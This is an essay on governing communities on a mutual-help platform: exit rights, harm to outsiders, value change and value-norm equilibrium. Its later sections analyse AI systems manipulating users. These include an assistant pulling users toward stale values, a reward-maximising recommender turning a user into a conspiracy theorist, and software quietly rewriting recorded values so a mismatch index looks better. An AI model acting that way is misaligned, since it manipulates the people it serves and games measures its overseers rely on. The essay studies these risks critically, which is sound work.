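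Poblet and Sierra conclude that uHelp satisfies four of the principles very well. The missing ones matter a great deal for self-rule, because members who can't change a rule or dispute a decision don't really govern themselves. Poblet and Sierra planned to add voting, structured debate, negotiation and mediation. Their high rating for monitoring is also generous, because Ostrom's monitors were accountable to the people they watched, whereas programmers control the software unless members can inspect and correct it. Nested layers also become relevant when a neighbour drives a patient to hospital.

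Ostrom's principles explain why shared resources last, but a resource can last without being shared fairly. The neighbours' group could have clear boundaries, regular votes and mild penalties, and survive for decades without admitting any refugees.

### Members who can't easily leave

The philosopher Leslie Green drew attention in 1994 to "internal minorities", or minorities within a minority group. Letting the group rule itself may leave them worse off. Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the people who most need to leave a community are often the least able to. Girls in a strictly patriarchal group, for example, may get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that no other life is open to them. Okin added that people shouldn't have to leave everyone they know to be treated fairly.

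Kukathas replies that people are still free to leave even if they would lose a lot by leaving, and that outside authorities often make things worse. The second point matters because most owners know little about the communities they host. The first is less helpful, because the right to leave protects people less when they would lose more by using it. Suppose membership of the neighbours' group is worth 10 units a month to someone, and the best alternative is worth 8, less 5 for the time it takes to earn trust there. The neighbours can then make their rules worse for this person by almost 7 units before leaving makes sense. If people could bring their reputation with them and the 5 fell to 1, that limit would fall to 3.

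Even when leaving is easy, the option to leave protects some members better than others. A community that loses its best driver has a reason to reconsider its rules, but the others may be relieved if a sick member who mostly asks for help leaves. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit can also remove the people most likely to press for improvement. Members therefore need a way to object to the rules as well as the option to leave.

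People also need to know what they are choosing between, but many rules are unwritten. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most of the norms they identified did not appear in communities' written rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found a pattern that a newcomer could hardly guess. In a community about games, place names such as "Utah" were unusually strong predictors of removal, apparently because its moderators are strict about staying on topic.

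People can belong to several online communities more easily than to several of the religious and cultural groups that Green and Okin had in mind. In the architecture of Osman and colleagues, a single device can hold the profiles of many communities, so someone who falls ill can join a patients' community without leaving their neighbourhood's. A platform owner who protected this freedom would help internal minorities without having to judge every community's rules.

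### Harm to outsiders

The right to leave a community doesn't protect people who never joined it. Gillett and Suzor (2021), in *INCELS ON REDDIT*, describe Reddit's long history of hosting communities that encouraged white supremacy or violence against women, and the criticism that it failed to enforce its own rules against them. Members of such a community may be content with how it runs, but the people they threaten have no vote in it.

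A defender of self-rule can answer that closing a community only moves it elsewhere, and there is some evidence for this worry. In 2021, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published a study of r/The_Donald and a community of incels, men who resent women for their lack of sexual relationships, after each had moved to its own website. Both had become less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but r/The_Donald's remaining users showed more signs of radicalisation. So closing a community can reduce its reach without making its members less dangerous. The case for acting is stronger when the platform provides the means of harm. If a group on the mutual-help platform used requests to find out where refugees lived, the owner could stop that even if the group found another website.

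Disputes between communities are usually less dramatic. Reddit tells people to follow the rules of the communities they take part in and not to interfere in others. This works fairly well for comments, because each one appears in a particular community. But when a neighbour gives a patient a lift, two communities are involved, and Reddit's rule doesn't settle whose rules apply. uHelp avoids this problem by keeping messages within each community, but then patients can't ask the neighbours for lifts.

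If the requester's community sets the rules for such a lift, the driver should see them before accepting. For safety, the stricter of the two communities' rules should apply. If a driver and a patient still disagree about what happened, a member of each community and one outsider could hear both of them.

### Dividing the decisions between the neighbours and the patients

A workable division for the two communities might look like this.

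| Decision | Common minimum | Left to the community | Left to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | No exclusion for reasons unconnected with the group's purpose | What that purpose is, within limits | Whether to apply |
| Who sees a request | Members know the audience before they post | The usual audience | A narrower audience |
| Collecting children | Basic checks on every helper | Stricter checks | Whom to trust with one's own child |
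| Ratings | Helpers know whether the requester can rate them | Whether to have them | Whether to give one |
| Sharing the work | Members can challenge a rule that cuts them off from help | A limit, a rota or neither | Whether to accept a particular request |
| Leaving | No penalty, and freedom to belong to both groups | How to say goodbye | When to go |

Someone has to approve the minimum. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing AI's influence on culture, would require a supermajority for rules that bind all communities and let communities opt out of rules that conflict with their values. On the mutual-help platform, a two-thirds majority of the 240 members is 160, so the 200 neighbours could impose a minimum on the patients without any patient's vote. Requiring a majority in each community would prevent this.

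But it would also let the neighbours veto the rule that protects the hostel families, as would a right to opt out. Rules that protect outsiders therefore can't depend on the consent of the people they restrain. The owner, or a public authority, has to impose them and give reasons. To limit this power, the owner could publish a short list of such rules, let an independent reviewer hear objections, and put everything else in the minimum to a vote in both communities.

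The limit on requests is a harder case. Suppose the neighbours adopt it by a large majority, and one of them then becomes seriously ill and needs three lifts a week. If the patients' group has enough drivers, this person can join it for the lifts and rely on the neighbours for everything else, so the owner can leave the limit as it is. If the group has too few drivers, the right to join another community helps this person very little, and the owner has good reason to require an exemption for members who are too ill to help in return.

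## How should rules change when members' values change?

An exemption for members who are too ill to help may suit the neighbours this year but not next year. If thirty families move away and thirty newcomers with small children replace them, the group's values change even though nobody has changed their mind. Circumstances can also change, for example when the bus to the hospital stops running and members who relied on it need lifts.

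Living under a rule can also change what people care about. Neighbours who keep count of favours for long enough may come to see help as a debt. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that after making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. But people can change their behaviour without changing their values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* points out that people often make short-term compromises and later return to what they care about.

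### Kinds of change and ways to design for them

Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, distinguish five kinds of value change.

| What changes | Their example | On the mutual-help platform |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | Members start to care about emissions from lifts |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Health, once wind turbines disturbed people living nearby | Drivers' health, once volunteers become exhausted |
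| Priorities | Car designers pay more attention to cyclists and pedestrians | Safety overtakes inclusion after a helper frightens a child |
| The meaning of a value | Privacy comes to mean control of data more than a room of one's own | Fairness comes to mean help according to need |
| What a value requires in practice | The European Union outlaws battery cages for hens | Safe collection of children comes to require a certificate |

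An owner who tracks only the weights that members give to values would miss changes in what members mean by those values. Members could keep giving fairness a weight of 0.4 for years while their idea of fairness changed, and a rule that nobody had objected to would then seem unfair.

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend anticipating changes where possible and monitoring values for as long as a technology is in use. They also suggest three design strategies. An adaptable system is one that people can alter, such as an app with adjustable settings. A system that is flexible in use lets people use it in different ways without altering it, as when members can send a request by app or telephone a coordinator. A value-robust system is good enough under several sets of values, even if it isn't the best under the current set.

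The earlier scores for who sees a request show how value robustness works. Over solidarity weights of 0.7 and 0.4, the wide rule, which shows requests to everyone, averages −0.005, and the friends-only rule averages 0.01. The friends-only rule is therefore more robust, although the wide rule scores higher at 0.7. The result depends on which future weights the owner includes, and with 0.7 and 0.5 the wide rule would have the higher average.

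Software can also track each person's changes separately. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes an agent that learns users' changing privacy norms and respects them when it shares information. The test covered only one action and used synthetic data. The method also can't weigh several people's norms against each other, which a shared rule requires.

### Equilibrium between values and norms

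Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose thinking about the whole process in terms of equilibrium, in which a system's members can act on their values and follow its norms at the same time. They accept that a near-equilibrium may be enough and that some disobedience can be useful. The paper is a research agenda that reports no experiments and gives no formulas for the measures it proposes.

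They list six kinds of mismatch, with examples that mostly come from a pandemic.

| What conflicts | Their example | On the mutual-help platform |
|---|---|---|
| A person's actions and own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it | A neighbour who values solidarity declines every request |
| A person's actions and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask | A driver cancels without the required notice |
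| A person's values and a norm | Mandatory vaccination | A patient who believes in help according to need faces the monthly limit |
| A person's values and the group's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks | A very private person belongs to a group that prizes openness |
| A norm and the group's values | A vaccination rule outlasts the pandemic | A limit adopted when drivers were scarce outlasts the shortage |
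| A norm and the group's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule | Hardly anyone gives the ratings that the rules require |

Not all of these are reasons to change a rule. The driver who cancels late may agree that people should give notice and simply be disorganised.

Equilibrium can be restored through norm revision, in which the organisation changes its rules, or value reflection, in which members reconsider their priorities or become aware of one they hadn't noticed. Ajmeri and colleagues want both. If only the rules ever change, the organisation may end up accommodating passing or eccentric demands, and its rules may have to become more rigid or more complicated, with separate exemptions for patients, carers and people who work nights.

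However, equilibrium is a poor moral standard by itself. If the neighbours all came to agree on excluding the hostel families, their group would be in equilibrium. A group can also reach equilibrium by losing the people who disagree. If the 200 neighbours accept the limit and the 40 patients don't, the rule suits 83% of members. If the patients then leave, it suits 100%, although neither the rule nor anyone's values have changed. An owner who tracks this percentage should also count the members who leave and ask them why.

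### Why a high compliance rate proves little

Obedience is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a weak sign of support because people obey rules for many reasons. Suppose members who agree with a rule follow it 98% of the time, while those who disagree follow it 94% of the time because they fear the penalty. If a quarter of members agree, overall compliance is 0.25 × 98% + 0.75 × 94% = 95%. If three quarters agree, it is 97%. An owner could easily overlook this two-point difference, even though support for the rule is three times as high in the second case.

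On a platform, compliance may also be automatic. If the app blocks a second request in the same month, every member complies with the limit, including a patient who has to cancel a hospital appointment as a result.

Pluralistic ignorance, which may have swayed the neighbours' vote on the hostel families, can even lead people to follow a rule that none of them supports. Each person expects the others to punish anyone who breaks it, and if the subject is taboo, nobody learns that the others also disagree with it. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on female genital cutting, which is widespread in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso although surveys there find low support for it.

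Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want to watch for other signs of mismatch, such as repeated violations, open challenges to a rule, falling trust in the organisation, and members' feelings about enforcement. They also suggest letting members test a rule by breaking it in a low-risk way and giving their reasons. For example, a volunteer might leave a compulsory rating blank and write that the driver was ill. This would probably work better for popular drivers than for patients, who depend on others' goodwill and may not dare to break a rule openly.

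The paper proposes combining these signs into indices for each member, for groups and for the whole system, and tracking them to see whether a mismatch is growing, shrinking or fluctuating. The indices would have to distinguish agreement from fear, and the paper doesn't explain how. The owner could ask members anonymously, or suspend the penalty for a randomly chosen half of them for a month. If compliance falls sharply in that half, much of it came from fear of the penalty. If it doesn't, members may agree with the rule, but they may also be acting out of habit or worrying about what others would think. The owner should also look for workarounds, such as patients asking relatives to open accounts so that they can make more requests.

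### When to revise a rule

A mismatch between members' values and a platform's norms can grow for a long time with little visible effect and then cause a sudden change. Ajmeri and colleagues describe two tipping points. In the first, a shift in values forces a change in the norms. For example, parents who no longer trust the platform to keep children safe might stop following its collection rules and make their own arrangements. In the second, a norm changes values in a lasting way. Members who joined a driving rota only because they had to might come to see driving patients as part of being a good neighbour. Nobody yet knows how to tell when a platform is close to either point, and Ajmeri and colleagues suggest studying this with mathematical models and simulations.

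Members lose trust in rules that lag behind circumstances, but a parent can't plan around rules that change every week. The owner could suspend a rule at once when it causes serious harm, but make permanent changes at a fixed review every six months. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) adds that organisations should not let a system become so ingrained in a process that they can't change or replace it.

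Ajmeri and colleagues outline a revision process that starts with finding which norm is causing a lasting mismatch. Software then searches for alternatives, such as a different condition or a milder penalty, and the people affected deliberate before the organisation adopts one. The search could save time, but the owner, engineers and members would still need to agree on who makes the final decision.

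### Holding members to their old values

Software that acts for members according to their past choices may slow change down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and pulls the user towards that record. If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, the user's values end up lagging behind by

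(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Here *w* is how quickly the user learns from circumstances, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its record. Without the pull, the lag is *v* / *w*. If *α* is four times *λ*, the lag is five times as long.

A member may not notice how much the assistant is holding them back. The gap between the member's values and the assistant's record of them is *v* / *λ*, which doesn't depend on the strength of the pull, so the record will look equally accurate to the member whether the assistant is holding them back a little or a lot.

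The effect grows if institutions follow their members' average values. When they do so as quickly as members learn, society in the model changes at half the speed it would if institutions didn't respond to members. With assistants that pull as strongly as in the example above, it changes at a sixth of that speed.

These results come from equations and simulations, and the model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish good changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights. If the town turned against refugees, a member who still wanted to welcome them would count as lagging behind.

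### Changing the members instead of the rule

A system that can influence its members' values may reach agreement by changing those values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. If each round is scored by his preferences at the time, showing him one scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. The total over three rounds is 100, so a system that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Always using his original preferences would prevent this, but if Bob believed in conspiracies at the start, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories.

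Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system often has to do nothing. The same difficulty arises outside software. *Choosing for changing selves I* discusses people deciding whether to become parents, who may expect a child to change what they value and must decide which values to consult.

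The same problem could arise on the mutual-help platform. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest building their indices into the objectives of adaptive software. A program designed to reduce the mismatch between the monthly limit and the patients' values could recommend an exemption, which would require drivers to give sixty more lifts a month. Or it could tell patients after every blocked request that good members give as much as they take, until they stopped believing in help according to need. Either approach would improve the index, but the messages would take almost no effort.

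Another problem is that the people the rule treats worst would be the ones asked to reconsider. Ajmeri and colleagues would prompt reflection when a member repeatedly can't satisfy both their values and the norms, and under the limit this would happen to the patients and hardly ever to the neighbours. Van de Poel describes a related argument by the philosopher Graham Oddie. People who care about each other may adjust their desires until they all want the same thing, but if one is an egoist, everyone else may end up adapting to the egoist.

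Software could hide the mismatch between the rules and a member's values by changing its record of those values. In this proposal, an agent that represents a member can re-evaluate the member's priorities, consulting the member "when necessary". If the agent lowered a patient's recorded concern for fairness without asking, the patient would be as unhappy as before, but the index would no longer show it.

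### Telling reflection from manipulation

Protecting members from all influence would also be a mistake, since people sometimes have good reason to change their values. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Van de Poel suggests that a change may be justified when it comes from new information or new experience. Neighbours who cook a meal with the hostel families and then change their minds about them have had such an experience. This justification would not apply if they changed their minds because the app secretly hid every post critical of refugees. A survey could give the same results in both cases, so the owner has to look at how the change came about.

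Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on a system's influence, which they have not tested:

- It should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments.
- The person should endorse the outcome afterwards.
- The change should not be too large or too fast, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- The system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
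- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

Each limit can miss some cases. Requiring people to endorse a change afterwards would not protect Bob, because he would endorse his new beliefs. Checking for inner conflict could miss a patient who has given up hope of getting lifts. Slow manipulation could stay within the limit on speed, and a misleading selection of true facts could pass the test of accuracy. Keeping options open is probably the most useful safeguard, because it lets people reverse changes that the other limits fail to prevent.

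Comparing a change with what would have happened otherwise can also protect prejudice. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that intervention may be right where existing preferences reflect discrimination. The owner may therefore try to change the minds of the 170 neighbours who voted to exclude the families, but should do so openly. A useful test is whether the method would still work if the neighbours knew what the owner was doing and why. By this test, the owner could invite people to a shared meal but could not secretly hide posts.

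Members also need a real chance of changing the owner's mind. If the patients' objections can't change the limit, asking them to reflect on their values only pressures them to accept it.

### Who may start, refuse and audit it

Any member should be able to start reconsidering their own values and correct the platform's record of them. A discussion proposed by the owner should include everyone the rule affects and open a review of the rule at the same time. Members also need a way to demand a review themselves. A petition requiring signatures from 20% of all members would need 48, more than all 40 patients could supply. A threshold of a quarter of the members in either community would be fairer, since ten patients could then start a review.

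Members should be free to refuse without giving a reason or losing access to help. The owner shouldn't treat a refusal as agreement with the rule, and software shouldn't change anyone's recorded values without their confirmation.

Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be open to audit but don't specify who should do it. The owner has an interest in the result, so the auditor should be independent and acceptable to both communities. The platform would need to log which messages it sent, to whom and for what purpose. It could also leave a random group of members out of each campaign, so the auditor could compare how much values changed with and without the messages. A large difference would show that the messages had influenced people. It wouldn't prove manipulation, because a good argument changes minds too, so the auditor would also have to read the messages and talk to some of the recipients.
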